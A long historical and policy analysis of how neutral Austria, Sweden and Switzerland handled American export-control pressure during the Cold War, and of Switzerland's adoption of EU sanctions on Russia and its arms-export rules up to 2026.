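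Two Austrian firms, Kapsch and Schrack, hoped to take over the 2 billion schilling order. They needed technology from the Canadian company Northern Telecom, but in August 1984 the Financial Times reported that Northern Telecom had withdrawn as well. The new favourite was Standard Elektrik Lorenz, a West German subsidiary of the American company ITT, which was confident of getting CoCom's approval. Lacina planned to plead the Austrians' case to CoCom in Paris, where Austria had no vote.

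Cases like this made many European businessmen suspect that the Americans were using export controls to help their own companies. The Frankfurter Allgemeine called it "technology protectionism". The Swiss trade ambassador, Franz Blankart, saw no evidence of such a motive and pointed out that American firms complained that the controls put them at a disadvantage. He may well have been right about the motive, but an Austrian company, unlike one in a CoCom country, had no government that could argue its case in CoCom and vote on it.

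### Swedish fighters and American engines

The Americans had complained about Swedish diversions long before Datasaab. According to Jensen-Eriksen, they approached many Swedish companies in the late 1950s and early 1960s to stop them from selling embargoed American electronics to the East. Foreign smugglers also used Sweden. Swedish police seized a VAX computer in a harbour before the German dealer Richard Müller could send it to the Soviet Union.

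Sweden found it harder than Austria to argue back because its defence depended on American technology. Even its home-built Viggen fighter had an engine based on an American design, and in 1978 the United States used its rights over that engine to stop Sweden from selling the Viggen to India. Four years later the Swedish parliament approved a successor, the Gripen, whose engine was also based on an American one. If the Americans had held up licences for it, the whole programme would have been late. Saab-Scania, which had owned half of Stansaab, also built the fighters.

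Sweden had also cooperated secretly with the American and British armed forces since the early Cold War, and a public quarrel over export controls might have raised questions about how independent Swedish defence was. The United States wanted a well-armed Sweden for its own reasons and was unlikely to cut it off entirely. But it could delay deliveries, and Sweden could not easily ignore a delay while it was building a fighter.

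Sweden dealt with the pressure quietly. *Dealing with a High Technology Vulnerability Trap*, a study of its response in the Nordic journal *Cooperation and Conflict*, found that the government and industry worked together informally and that the subject caused little debate at home. It concluded that Sweden could adjust its policy in ways that suited both its neutrality and its domestic politics. On 27 February 1986 the government issued an ordinance on high technology. A note to the English text of *Austria: Foreign Trade Act Amendments* (1986) describes this ordinance and the Swiss one of December 1985 as steps similar to Austria's.

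Within about fourteen months, all three countries had introduced new rules. Each could say it was acting on its own authority, although the United States was pressing all three.

### High technology in exports to the East

If neutrality had left these countries free to trade, high-technology goods should have made up a larger share of their exports to the Soviet Union and the rest of communist Eastern Europe than of CoCom members' exports there. Stankövsky tested this with figures on that share for each country.

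| Share of high technology in exports to the East (percent) | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Switzerland | 23.2 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Sweden | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Finland | 3.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| West Germany | 8.9 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| All OECD countries | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.7 |

In 1986 high technology made up 3.8 percent of Austria's exports to the East, compared with 11.5 percent of West Germany's and 21.2 percent of Switzerland's. Its share of Austria's exports to the whole world was also low, at 8.4 percent, against 14.8 percent for West Germany and 20.8 percent for Switzerland. The gap between Austria and West Germany in the East therefore does not by itself show that Austria lost sales by giving in to the Americans, even though West Germany belonged to CoCom and Austria did not.

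This explains only part of the difference. High technology made up about the same share of Swiss exports to the East as of Swiss exports elsewhere, but its share of Austrian exports to the East was less than half its share of Austrian exports elsewhere. Something was already holding back Austria's high-technology sales to the East in 1980, before the American campaign. The share was slightly higher in 1986 than in 1980, so the 1985 law did not visibly reduce it. Stankövsky likewise concludes that taking part in the embargo did not harm Austria's exports to the East. The figures end too early to test the much broader law of 1988.

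They are also a poor measure of embargoed trade, because most of the high technology in them was for civilian use and not on CoCom's list. In 1981 the United States exported 56.5 million dollars' worth of high technology to the Soviet Union under a similarly broad definition, but only 18.7 million dollars' worth was on the American control list. The difference was even bigger for Switzerland, whose ceiling on listed goods equalled 2.7 percent of its exports to the Soviet bloc in 1986. Nearly all the high technology it sold there must therefore have been unlisted, so Switzerland's 21.2 percent does not show that the Swiss ignored the embargo.

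Sweden's share did fall, and in exports to the Soviet Union alone it fell from 9.0 to 5.3 percent. The new caution after Datasaab might explain this, and so might the completion of the Datasaab order itself. By Stankövsky's figures, Sweden sold the Soviet Union only about 37 million dollars' worth of high technology in 1980, so one contract for 320 million kronor, or more than 70 million dollars, could have made up much of the total over several years.

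Trade statistics also leave out the costs that companies complained about most, such as the telephone exchanges that Ericsson decided not to sell to Hungary, or the sales in the West that an Austrian firm lost while it waited six months for a chip. They don't include smuggled goods either, so if the controls stopped a smuggler, Austria's official exports stayed the same.

### Which neutrals received preferential treatment

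The sources seem to disagree about which neutral states the United States rewarded. Rathkolb, relying on a Wall Street Journal article of September 1987, writes that Switzerland and Sweden had "preferential treatment" by then, while Austria did not. Stankövsky reports that in July 1989 the United States created a zone to which American firms could send most controlled goods without an individual licence. The zone covered the CoCom countries, Switzerland and Finland, but not Austria or Sweden.

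Both accounts can be correct, because there were several levels of privilege. A country could get licences faster and still need one for each controlled shipment. Sweden probably had some advantage of this kind in 1987, but it still did not qualify for the licence-free zone in 1989. Switzerland had faster licensing and also qualified for the zone.

Austria moved up one level after its 1988 law. The Americans applied their "15/15" rule to its licences, evidently named after the two periods of 15 working days in the 1985 act. By mid-1989 they had almost stopped criticising Austrian controls. Austria now applied CoCom's list to all its exports, but it still did not have 5(k) status and was waiting for admission to the licence-free zone when Stankövsky wrote in early 1990.

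Finland still settled its Soviet trade through a clearing agreement, which let officials check every export. This helps explain its place in the zone, even though it had refused in the 1950s to stop selling its own strategic goods to the Soviet Union. Austria had ended its clearing agreements with the Eastern countries by 1970, and so lost one of its few ways of seeing what its companies sold there.

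## Switzerland's adoption of EU sanctions on Russia

During the Cold War, Switzerland followed much of the Western embargo while denying that it took part. In February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Swiss government openly adopted the European Union's sanctions, which covered private bank accounts and civilian trade as well as strategic goods.

### Four days in February 2022

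The EU adopted its first package of sanctions on 23 February, after Russia had recognised two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine, and a second on 25 February, the day after the invasion. The Swiss government condemned the attack but did not join the sanctions. According to 24 News HD's *Switzerland adopts same sanctions as EU against Russia* (2022), the government initially said only that nobody would be able to use Switzerland to get around them. Swiss banks could not take new business from people on the EU's list and had to report existing business with them, but they did not have to freeze accounts, so listed people could still withdraw their money.

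Switzerland had followed the same policy since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It banned some trade and investment in Crimea but otherwise only blocked attempts to evade the EU's sanctions. The reasoning was close to that of the *courant normal*.

In 2022 this policy lasted less than a week. Thousands of people demonstrated in Bern on 26 February, and most of the large parties wanted sanctions, though the largest, the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), did not. The EU and the United States also wanted Switzerland to join the sanctions. On 27 February Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister and that year's president, said publicly that a freeze on Russian assets was very likely.

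The next day the government adopted both EU packages without exception, after examining whether they were compatible with neutrality, according to finews.asia's *Switzerland Adopts EU Sanctions*. Banks had to freeze the assets of everyone listed, including President Vladimir Putin. The government also closed Swiss airspace to Russian aircraft, partly suspended a visa agreement and barred several people close to Putin from entering the country. For the entry bans, it cited its constitutional powers to protect Switzerland's security, independence and neutrality, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022).

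The government named Russia's attack as the deciding factor, while Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* describes a decision made under international pressure. The attack alone cannot explain the timing, because the government kept its weaker policy for days after the invasion. During those days the United States, the EU and their allies announced much harsher measures, including some against Russia's central bank, and Switzerland began to look like a way around them. No government is known to have held up supplies to Switzerland, as the United States did in 1951. But Swiss banks depend on access to dollars and euros, and any bank that kept serving sanctioned Russians would have risked losing it.

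Switzerland had been moving towards open participation in sanctions for more than thirty years when it adopted the EU sanctions on Russia in 2022. The decision was a clear break with its 2014 policy, but a less sharp deviation from Swiss traditions than Reuters' *Neutral Swiss adopt EU sanctions against Russia in break with past* (2022) claimed.

### Iraq in 1990 and the Embargo Act

Until 1990 Switzerland stayed out of nearly all economic sanctions, even those of the United Nations, which it joined only in 2002. On 6 August 1990 the UN Security Council ordered an embargo on Iraq for invading Kuwait. The Swiss government chose to apply it the next day, although the UN could not bind non-members.

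A UN embargo was fairly easy to reconcile with neutrality, because almost every country took part and neither Cold War bloc opposed it. In 2022 Russia could veto any UN sanctions against itself, so Switzerland had to decide whether to join one group of states against another. It had adopted EU sanctions before, for example against Yugoslavia and Belarus, but never so broadly against a great power.

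Switzerland's sanctions on Russia are based on the Embargo Act, in force since 2003. The act lets the government apply sanctions imposed by the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), or Switzerland's most important trading partners. The sanctions must promote respect for international law, particularly human rights. As a UN member, Switzerland has to apply UN sanctions, but it can choose whether to apply the others.

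The act lets the government adopt the EU's measures in full, in part or not at all, but not impose its own sanctions. Its reference to trading partners also made Switzerland's economic dependence part of its sanctions law. If a small, distant country imposed sanctions for the same breach of international law, the Swiss government could not use the act to join them.

People who deliberately break the sanctions face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 francs, five times the maximum fine under the Cold War certificate system. In serious cases, they face up to five years in prison. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) administers the sanctions and investigates suspected breaches.

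### From an EU package to Swiss law

An EU sanctions package has no force in Switzerland until the Swiss authorities write it into an ordinance. Law firm Baker McKenzie's commentary *Swiss government partially implements the 20th EU sanctions package* describes a two-step process. The economics department can add names to the sanctions lists on its own authority. The government as a whole then decides on the broader measures, such as export bans and banking restrictions.

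Switzerland adopted EU sanctions quickly in 2022 but has taken months to adopt recent packages. It adopted the first two packages within five days, and measures the EU imposed on 9 and 15 March took effect in Switzerland on 25 March, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022). The dates below come mainly from government announcements, beginning with the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2025) on the 18th package.

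| EU package | EU adoption | New names on Swiss lists | Most broader measures in force | Days from EU adoption to broader measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 18 July 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 104 |
| 19th | 23 October 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 126 |
| 20th | 23 April 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 119 |
| 21st | 23 July 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 105 |

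In May 2026, Baker McKenzie described a "widening time gap" between the EU's adoption of sanctions and Switzerland's. The gap has since narrowed slightly for the broader measures, but for names added to the sanctions list it has grown, from 25 days for the EU's 18th package to 104 days for the 21st. Swiss banks were therefore not legally required to freeze the account of a person the EU listed in July 2026 until more than three months later, though many would have acted sooner to protect their business in the EU.

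The government says that it examines each package case by case, which takes time. The examination has rarely changed the result much.

### What Switzerland adopted

By November 2026 Switzerland had followed the EU through 21 sanctions packages. With the latest package, it banned dealings with 33 Russian banks, four airports and two ports, according to 24 Канал's *Санкції проти Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. It also widened its export ban on goods that Russia uses to build drones and develop its aerospace industry. Another new rule bars Russian citizens and residents from buying stakes in Swiss companies that provide crypto services, according to a translated notice from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, in Mr. Sanctions' *November 6, 2026* (2026).

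Beyond weapons, Switzerland bans the sale to Russia of goods that could strengthen Russian industry or Russia's military and technological capabilities, and it has repeatedly added to the list. In February 2026 it extended its ban on services to include some in advanced technology and artificial intelligence, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2026). The Russia sanctions contain no allowance like the one during the Cold War, when Swiss firms could sell the Soviet bloc a limited value of listed Swiss goods each year.

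Russian buyers can still try to obtain banned goods through companies in other countries, and several of the newer measures target this trade. Switzerland applies stricter export controls to a list of companies, some of them outside Russia. It added 31 companies with the 17th package, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Switzerland joins 17th package of EU sanctions against Russia*, and 26 with the 18th. It added another 60 with the 20th, according to Reuters (2026), and 41 more with the 21st.

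In October 2025 the government also gave SECO the power to warn an exporter about a suspicious transaction and to require a permit before the goods leave. If a Swiss toolmaker with no customers in Central Asia suddenly receives a large order from a new trading company there, SECO can now hold up the shipment even if the buyer isn't on any sanctions list.

In August 2026 Switzerland went further and banned exports of certain sensitive goods to the whole of Kyrgyzstan. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2026) describes the ban as Switzerland's first use of the "Anti-Circumvention Tool", which the EU had already used. On the same day the government ordered Swiss sellers of tankers to include a clause forbidding transfer to Russia in their contracts with buyers in third countries. This is a re-export control of the kind that Swiss companies had themselves accepted from American suppliers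 for decades.

### What Switzerland left out

Switzerland has made few exceptions in adopting the EU's sanctions. In March 2022 the government declined to follow the EU in banning the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. It also postponed adopting a rule in the EU's 12th package that required companies to report certain transfers of money out of the EU, then rejected it in October 2025.

The other recent exceptions concern companies outside Russia. In October 2025 the government did not apply the EU's ban on dealings with two Chinese regional banks, saying there was no sign that Swiss institutions did business with them. In May 2026 it left seven companies in an unnamed third country off its list. The official reason, according to Bloomberg's *Switzerland Adopts Most of EU’s New Russia Sanctions Package* (2026), was that "operational measures" already prevented these companies from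 evading the sanctions.

If Swiss banks really had no dealings with the two Chinese banks, not sanctioning those banks did little for Russia, but it avoided a dispute between Switzerland and China. Switzerland has given up nearly all independence in its trade policy towards Russia but has kept some in its dealings with third countries, where the EU's measures are more controversial and Swiss interests are different.

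### Frozen assets and the criticism from Washington

In August 2026, about 2,790 people and organisations were subject to asset freezes in Switzerland. SECO valued the frozen assets at about 7.4 billion francs in the spring of 2025. They also include 14 properties, according to the Russian state media report *Швейцарцы отвергли ужесточение принципа нейтралитета* (Илюхин, 2026). By 2025, SECO had opened several dozen criminal proceedings over suspected breaches.

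Switzerland also follows the EU in removing people from its sanctions lists. In November 2026 it removed the businessmen Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman after the EU had done so, according to *Швейцария присоединилась к 21-му пакету антироссийских санкций ЕС* (Карпенко, 2026), an article in a Russian outlet.

American critics thought the Swiss were freezing far too little. In May 2022 the US Helsinki Commission, a body made up mainly of members of Congress, called Switzerland a leading enabler of Putin, and Cassis protested to the American secretary of state. In March 2023 the American ambassador in Bern, Scott Miller, told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that Switzerland could freeze another 50 to 100 billion francs. The following month the G7 ambassadors complained in a letter to the Swiss government. They wanted Switzerland to join their task force on Russian assets and to stop lawyers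 from using professional secrecy to hide who owned companies and trusts.

The Swiss replied that they could freeze only the assets of people on the sanctions lists, and that most Russians with money in Switzerland were not listed. By late 2022 banks had reported about 46 billion francs in Russian deposits, less than the low end of Miller's range. But the reporting duty did not cover Russians who lived in Switzerland or held an EU passport, and it could easily miss assets held in someone else's name. The Swiss Bankers Association had estimated total Russian wealth in Swiss banks at 150 to 200 billion francs. Miller's figure may have been too high, but the critics had a strong case that nobody could check it without knowing who owned the assets. In 2025 the Swiss parliament passed a law creating a register of the real owners of companies, which officials can consult but the public cannot.

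Switzerland did not join the G7 task force. The government said it already worked with the group's members and saw no need for formal membership. Swiss officials had given much the same answer about CoCom in the 1980s, when they enforced CoCom's list but would not consult its members on individual Swiss sales.

### Russia's response

On 7 March 2022 Russia gave Switzerland, despite its neutrality, the same "unfriendly" status as NATO members, listing it with the United States, the whole EU and several other countries.

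In the summer of 2022, Ukraine asked Switzerland to act as its protecting power in Russia. A protecting power looks after the interests of one state in another when the two have broken off relations, for example by helping its citizens with consular matters. Switzerland has done this for the United States in Iran since 1980. Both sides must agree, and in August Russia refused. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman said that Switzerland had lost its neutral status and could neither mediate nor represent Ukraine.

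Russia applied this judgement selectively. It let Switzerland continue to represent Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia, as Switzerland had done since the two countries' war in 2008. But in the summer of 2022 Russian officials demanded that UN-led talks on a new Syrian constitution move out of Geneva, and the round planned for July did not take place.

In June 2024 Switzerland hosted a large conference on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort. It did not invite Russia, which had said it had no interest in coming. The conference gathered support for Ukraine's position but could not mediate, because Russia was absent.

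The Swiss government continued to offer to host talks. In August 2025 Cassis said that Putin could come to Geneva for peace talks without facing arrest, although the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him and Switzerland is a member of the court. American and Ukrainian officials met in Geneva in November 2025 to discuss a peace agreement, and Russian negotiators joined them there for talks in February 2026. The United States and China had also held trade talks in the city in May 2025.

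Russia's return to Geneva weakens the claim that a neutral country is no longer useful as a venue once it adopts sanctions. The Americans mediated the talks, and they and the Russians needed little from Switzerland beyond rooms and security. Switzerland has lost the more demanding role of representing Ukraine in Moscow, at least in this war, because Russia has not agreed to it. That role would have required Russia to deal with Swiss diplomats continuously and trust them with sensitive cases.

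### Austria and Raiffeisen Bank International

EU sanctions regulations apply directly in Austria, as in every other member state, so Austria did not have to decide separately in February 2022 whether to adopt the sanctions on Russia. It had joined the EU in 1995 and changed its constitution so that it could take part in the Union's foreign policy, including economic sanctions.

As an EU member, Austria has a vote on sanctions, which Switzerland lacks. All member governments must agree to a new package, so Austria can object before it becomes law, much as Denmark could in CoCom. In December 2023, Austria reportedly held up the 12th package until Ukraine removed an Austrian bank, Raiffeisen Bank International, from a list of companies it accused of supporting the war. Switzerland can only decide afterwards whether to adopt a package, and under the Embargo Act it cannot change what the EU has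 agreed.

Austria's vote in Brussels did not protect Raiffeisen from US pressure. Raiffeisen owned the largest Western bank in Russia, which earned about half of the group's profits in 2023. EU law did not require Raiffeisen to leave Russia, although the European Central Bank pressed it to shrink its business there. Russian restrictions prevented it from freely taking its profits out of the country.

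In December 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that allowed the US Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks for transactions that helped Russia's military industry. A sanctioned bank could lose its accounts with American banks and, with them, its ability to make payments in dollars.

Raiffeisen was then planning to use its Russian profits to buy a stake worth about 1.5 billion euros in the Austrian construction company Strabag. The seller was a Russian company linked to the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska. The parent bank in Vienna would have received the shares, allowing it to move money out of Russia. American officials objected, and in May 2024 the deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, warned Raiffeisen in writing that it could lose access to the American financial system. The bank dropped the purchase within days.

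Raiffeisen was also vulnerable in Russia. Rasperia, the Russian company that owned the Strabag stake, sued the bank in Kaliningrad. In 2024 the court there blocked the sale of Raiffeisen's Russian subsidiary, and in January 2025 it ordered the subsidiary to pay Rasperia about 2 billion euros in damages. Raiffeisen had cut its lending in Russia sharply, but it still owned the subsidiary at the end of 2025.

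In the world wars, neutral countries gained some bargaining power because both sides needed their goods or currency. Raiffeisen depended on both sides, but neither needed the bank enough to make concessions. The Americans could cut off its dollars and the Russians could seize its profits, while the bank had almost no means of putting pressure on either government. The Austrian government could plead for Raiffeisen in Brussels, where it had a vote, but it had no such vote in Washington and no influence over Russian courts.

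### The neutrality initiative

Opponents of Switzerland's 2022 decision tried to reverse it by amending the constitution. People close to the SVP launched a popular initiative, a proposal that goes to a national vote if it collects 100,000 signatures. Christoph Blocher, a billionaire former minister and the party's best-known politician, was a leading supporter.

The constitution already instructed the government and parliament to protect neutrality but did not define it. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the proposal would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed" and barred Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance unless it was under attack or about to be. It would also have prohibited sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures against circumvention.

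The second exception would have allowed Switzerland to return to its policy of 24 February 2022. It would have had to lift most of its sanctions on Russia while the war lasted, but could have stopped companies from using Swiss territory to evade EU sanctions. The proposal was therefore less radical than a return to unrestricted trade, though how much less would have depended on how circumvention was defined. A broad definition might have allowed the government to keep many of the export controls, while a narrow one would have made Switzerland an attractive place for Russian money and purchasing agents.

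Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026) reports that supporters argued Switzerland had moved too close to the EU and NATO, especially since 2022. They also wanted the country to make more of its role as a mediator, and could point out that Russia had rejected Switzerland as a protecting power because of the sanctions. But Russian negotiators had returned to Geneva before the vote.

The government replied that sanctions against a state that had broken international law support the international order, and that Switzerland could impose them and remain neutral. It wanted to remain free to decide case by case. A fixed rule would also not have reduced the country's dependence on the EU, which was very unlikely to have accepted a large gap in its sanctions at the centre of its own market.

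Suspicion of its backers' motives also contributed to the initiative's defeat, according to Swissinfo's analysis. Blocher's family company still operated two subsidiaries in Russia. A Swiss investigation had found indications of ties between the subsidiaries and sanctioned military manufacturers, according to Zoria (2026), in *Swiss voters crush neutrality initiative that would have ended sanctions against Russia*. The Kremlin's public endorsement of the proposal, reported by Ruberry (2026) in *Swiss vote down neutrality measures*, was awkward for a campaign that promised to keep Switzerland impartial.

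On 27 September 2026, more than 70 percent of voters and every canton rejected the initiative, which needed a majority of both to pass. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) quotes Cassis as saying that "this result is not a vote against neutrality" and that Switzerland would continue to decide on sanctions case by case. The Geneva newspaper *Le Temps* interpreted the result as approval of how the government applies neutrality.

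The vote left the Embargo Act unchanged, so the government may still choose whether to join EU sanctions on a country at war. A future government could take a stricter view of neutrality and decline to join them without changing any law. Five weeks after the vote, the government adopted the EU's 21st package of sanctions on Russia.

If the initiative had passed, it would have protected trade only with countries at war. The government could still have joined Western export controls against a rival such as China in peacetime. Switzerland accepted the American demands of 1951 under similar conditions. During a war, however, the initiative would have made it easier for the government to refuse sanctions, because ministers could have told Brussels and Washington that the constitution did not allow them. Without such a rule, foreign governments know that a Swiss refusal is a political choice that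 enough pressure might change.

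## Swiss arms exports and the duty to treat both sides equally

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia within four days of the invasion, but it would not let Germany give Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition that Germany had owned for decades. Switzerland stayed neutral on weapons against the wishes of its closest partners, and despite warnings from its own arms makers that they would lose orders.

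### The War Materiel Act and equal treatment

Under the equal-treatment rule, any limit on private arms sales must cover both belligerents. Switzerland applies this rule through its War Materiel Act. Exporters need a licence for war materiel, the Swiss legal category for weapons, ammunition and equipment made for combat. Officials may grant one only if the export complies with international law, including the law of neutrality.

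More strictly, the Act also bans any export to a country involved in an armed conflict. Parliament chose this ban in late 2021, a few months before Russia's invasion, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that the ban goes beyond the law of neutrality, because it also covers civil wars and goods that could play no part in the fighting. Parliament can relax the ban, but Switzerland would still have to treat belligerents equally.

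Governments that buy Swiss war materiel usually sign a non-re-export declaration, a promise not to pass the goods on without Swiss consent. Swiss firms had to accept similar American re-export controls during the Cold War. When a buyer asks for consent, Swiss officials have to apply the equal-treatment rule again.

If Switzerland let another European country give Swiss-made guns to Ukraine, it would favour Ukraine, because it has an arms embargo on Russia. It could treat the two equally only by lifting the embargo or refusing the request. Switzerland would not arm Russia, the aggressor, so it also had to refuse requests to arm Ukraine, the country under attack. The refusals affected Ukraine far more than the embargo affected Russia, because Ukraine depended on foreign deliveries, while Russia has a huge arms industry of its own.

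### Requests from Germany, Denmark and Spain

In 2022 Germany twice asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine 12,400 rounds for the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank with Swiss-designed guns. Ukraine needed the rounds to shoot down cruise missiles and drones. Switzerland refused both times. Robert Habeck, the German vice-chancellor, said, "I cannot understand why Switzerland does not provide Gepard ammunition".

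Switzerland also turned down Denmark, which wanted to send Piranha III armoured vehicles, and Spain, which wanted to send two 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns. It refused the Netherlands too. In a 2023 resolution, the European Parliament regretted the Swiss ban and urged Switzerland to change course.

The Swiss could not have stopped a German train loaded with ammunition from leaving for Ukraine. Germany kept its promise anyway, probably because it asks its own arms customers for similar promises and did not want to show them that such promises could be broken.

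### What the arms industry lost

Swiss exports of war materiel fell after the refusals and then recovered. According to SECO, they totalled about 955 million francs in 2022, 697 million in 2023 and 665 million in 2024. Swissinfo's *Swiss arms exports jump 43% to CHF948 million* reports that they rose by 43 percent to 948.2 million in 2025. Part of the fall in 2023 was unrelated to Ukraine, because a large air-defence order for Qatar had raised the 2022 figure.

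Germany, the loudest critic, was also the biggest customer in 2025, buying 386.4 million francs' worth, about 41 percent of the total. That December, Brigitte Haeberli-Koller, a member of the upper house, argued for looser rules, saying "our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us", according to ThePrint. But Italy, another neighbour, was also among the five largest buyers. The government estimates that about 80 percent of Swiss military exports go to other European countries (Keaten, 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*).

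The refusals may have done harm despite the recovery. Arms makers often deliver years after they sign a contract, so the 2025 figure may include orders from before the dispute, and contracts lost since then may not lower the figures until later.

The best-documented loss concerns the Gepard ammunition itself. After Switzerland refused Germany's requests to give away 12,400 old rounds, Germany ordered 300,000 new ones in February 2023 from the German company Rheinmetall. Rheinmetall set up a production line for them at Unterlüß in northern Germany, outside Swiss control.

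The Swiss government said in 2025 that a growing number of countries were excluding Switzerland from procurement projects and supply chains, and it blamed the refusals over Ukraine, according to Inquisitr's *Swiss voters loosen arms export rules but keep Ukraine excluded* (2026). The French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, warned in November 2026 that French and Swiss companies might have fewer chances to work together if the restrictions stayed. Both statements are plausible, but both governments wanted the rules changed, and neither statement includes a figure for the lost business.

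The industry association Swissmem made the broadest claim. Its campaign fact sheet *Security requires industrial capabilities* (2026) argued that foreign customers had also come to doubt Swiss dual-use goods, including machine tools and microchips, because they feared Switzerland might later restrict their use. By Swissmem's count, the dual-use industry employs about 137,000 people, compared with 14,000 in the arms industry. If the claim is right, the rules on weapons could do more damage outside the arms industry than inside it. But the fact sheet names no customer who turned down a Swiss chip or machine tool for this reason.

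### The revision of the Act

The revision began as an attempt to let other countries pass Swiss weapons on to Ukraine. Journal21's *Verunglücktes Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026) reports that the right-wing SVP opposed this, and that parliament settled on a broad relaxation of arms export rules that still excluded Ukraine. In February 2025, the government had asked only for more leeway to authorise exports in special situations, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government wants more leeway to export war materiel*. Parliament passed the broader amendment on 19 December 2025.

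Left-wing parties and humanitarian groups opposed the amendment. terre des hommes schweiz objected in *Center-right wants arms exports to unjust regimes and terrorist groups* (2025) that Swiss weapons could now go to countries in civil war but still not to Ukraine. Opponents forced a referendum with 58,767 valid signatures (Schweizerische Bundeskanzlei, *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025 des Bundesgesetzes*, 2026). On 29 November 2026, two months after rejecting the neutrality initiative, voters approved the amendment with 54.3 percent in favour.

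Most SVP voters supported the amendment, although people close to their party had launched the neutrality initiative, according to Tachles' *«Neutrale» Schweize lockerte Waffenexporte*. The amendment helps Swiss arms makers without letting Switzerland arm Ukraine, which makes it easier to support both.

The new text of the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026) lifts the ban on exports to countries in conflict for a list of partner states. Officials must license exports to these states unless there are extraordinary circumstances and Swiss foreign policy, neutrality or security interests require a refusal. The list has 36 countries: all the EU members, Norway, Iceland, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Argentina. Eleven joined the list only in July 2026. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not on it.

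The government may also depart from the licensing criteria for any other country in extraordinary circumstances, if Swiss foreign policy or security interests require it. If it does so for a single case, it must inform parliament's security committees within 24 hours. A general exception may last up to four years, and the government can extend it once.

Buyers will no longer routinely have to sign a non-re-export declaration. The government will ask for one only if foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, and will normally waive it for parts that a foreign manufacturer builds into its own products. Switzerland already waives it for partner states if the Swiss parts make up less than 50 percent of the product's manufacturing value, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026). That limit is far higher than the Entente's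 2 percent or the 10 to 15 percent that Swiss officials allowed in the 1980s. A similar exemption in the Swiss sanctions rules covers parts for military equipment. Swiss components can therefore reach Ukraine inside German weapons, even though Swiss shells cannot be sent there.

The amendment would not have changed the answer to Germany. SECO has said that the equal-treatment rule still requires it to refuse requests to pass Swiss war materiel to Ukraine, Swissinfo reports. The new text does not release buyers from declarations they have already signed. According to Tachles, the government must stop exporting if it learns that a partner state is passing new deliveries on to Ukraine.

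The change matters more for a future war. A country that buys shells without signing a declaration can later give them away without asking Switzerland. But the government may demand a declaration if it expects a conflict with neutrality, which is when a buyer would most want the freedom to pass the shells on. Cautious buyers may therefore still doubt Swiss suppliers, though less than before.

The government decides when the amendment takes effect and plans to settle the details in the first half of 2027. The old rules still applied in early December 2026.

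### Arms for the United States at war

Switzerland has also applied these rules to the United States. After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, it banned arms exports to the countries taking part and closed its airspace to flights connected with the war. It later lifted both bans, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ.

The case came up again in 2026, with more at stake for Swiss companies. The United States had bought 94.2 million francs' worth of Swiss war materiel the year before, more than any other country except Germany. On 28 February, American and Israeli forces began air strikes on Iran. *Federal Council has made up its mind* (Marjanović, 2026) reports that the Swiss government took two weeks to classify the conflict as a war that triggered the law of neutrality. The government then rejected two American requests for military flights over Switzerland and allowed three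 others.

On 20 March the government announced that it could not authorise exports of war materiel to the United States while the conflict lasted. It had issued no new licences since the first day of the strikes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026). It had stopped granting definitive licences for Israel and Iran long before, so in practice the decision affected only American buyers.

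American buyers could still use the licences they already had. The government found that the goods had no relevance to the war at that time, and it asked experts from three ministries to keep checking them and to review exports of dual-use goods. Evelyne Schmid, a professor of international law at the University of Lausanne, said that officials could legally have suspended or revoked existing licences, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US*. By leaving them in force, Switzerland avoided the step most likely to anger Washington. Swissmem still called the decision premature, while the Social Democrats thought it too weak.

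Defence Minister Martin Pfister said he did not fear a backlash from President Donald Trump, since the Americans knew the principles of Swiss foreign policy. The United States and Iran agreed on a truce in mid-June, but American forces attacked again in July (Frank 2026, *US-Militär greift Iran wieder an*). Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists no end date for the Swiss suspension in its entry *Federal Council strengthens export controls toward the United States on neutrality grounds*.

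Under the amended Act, Switzerland would probably not have to stop all new licences in a similar war, because the United States is on the partner list. The government says that a partner at war may still receive Swiss war materiel if it does not use the materiel in that war. This condition will be hard to enforce, because Switzerland does not inspect war materiel in the listed countries after delivery and would have to rely on the American government's assurances.

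### Reliability and impartiality

During the Cold War, foreign governments restricted what neutral companies could sell, but in this case Switzerland's own neutrality restricted its companies, without any foreign request. The restriction also affected buyers who were not at war, such as Germany, which found in 2022 that it could not freely use ammunition it had bought decades earlier. An army choosing between a Swiss and a German supplier has to consider that Switzerland may refuse consent or stop deliveries when a war makes the goods urgent.

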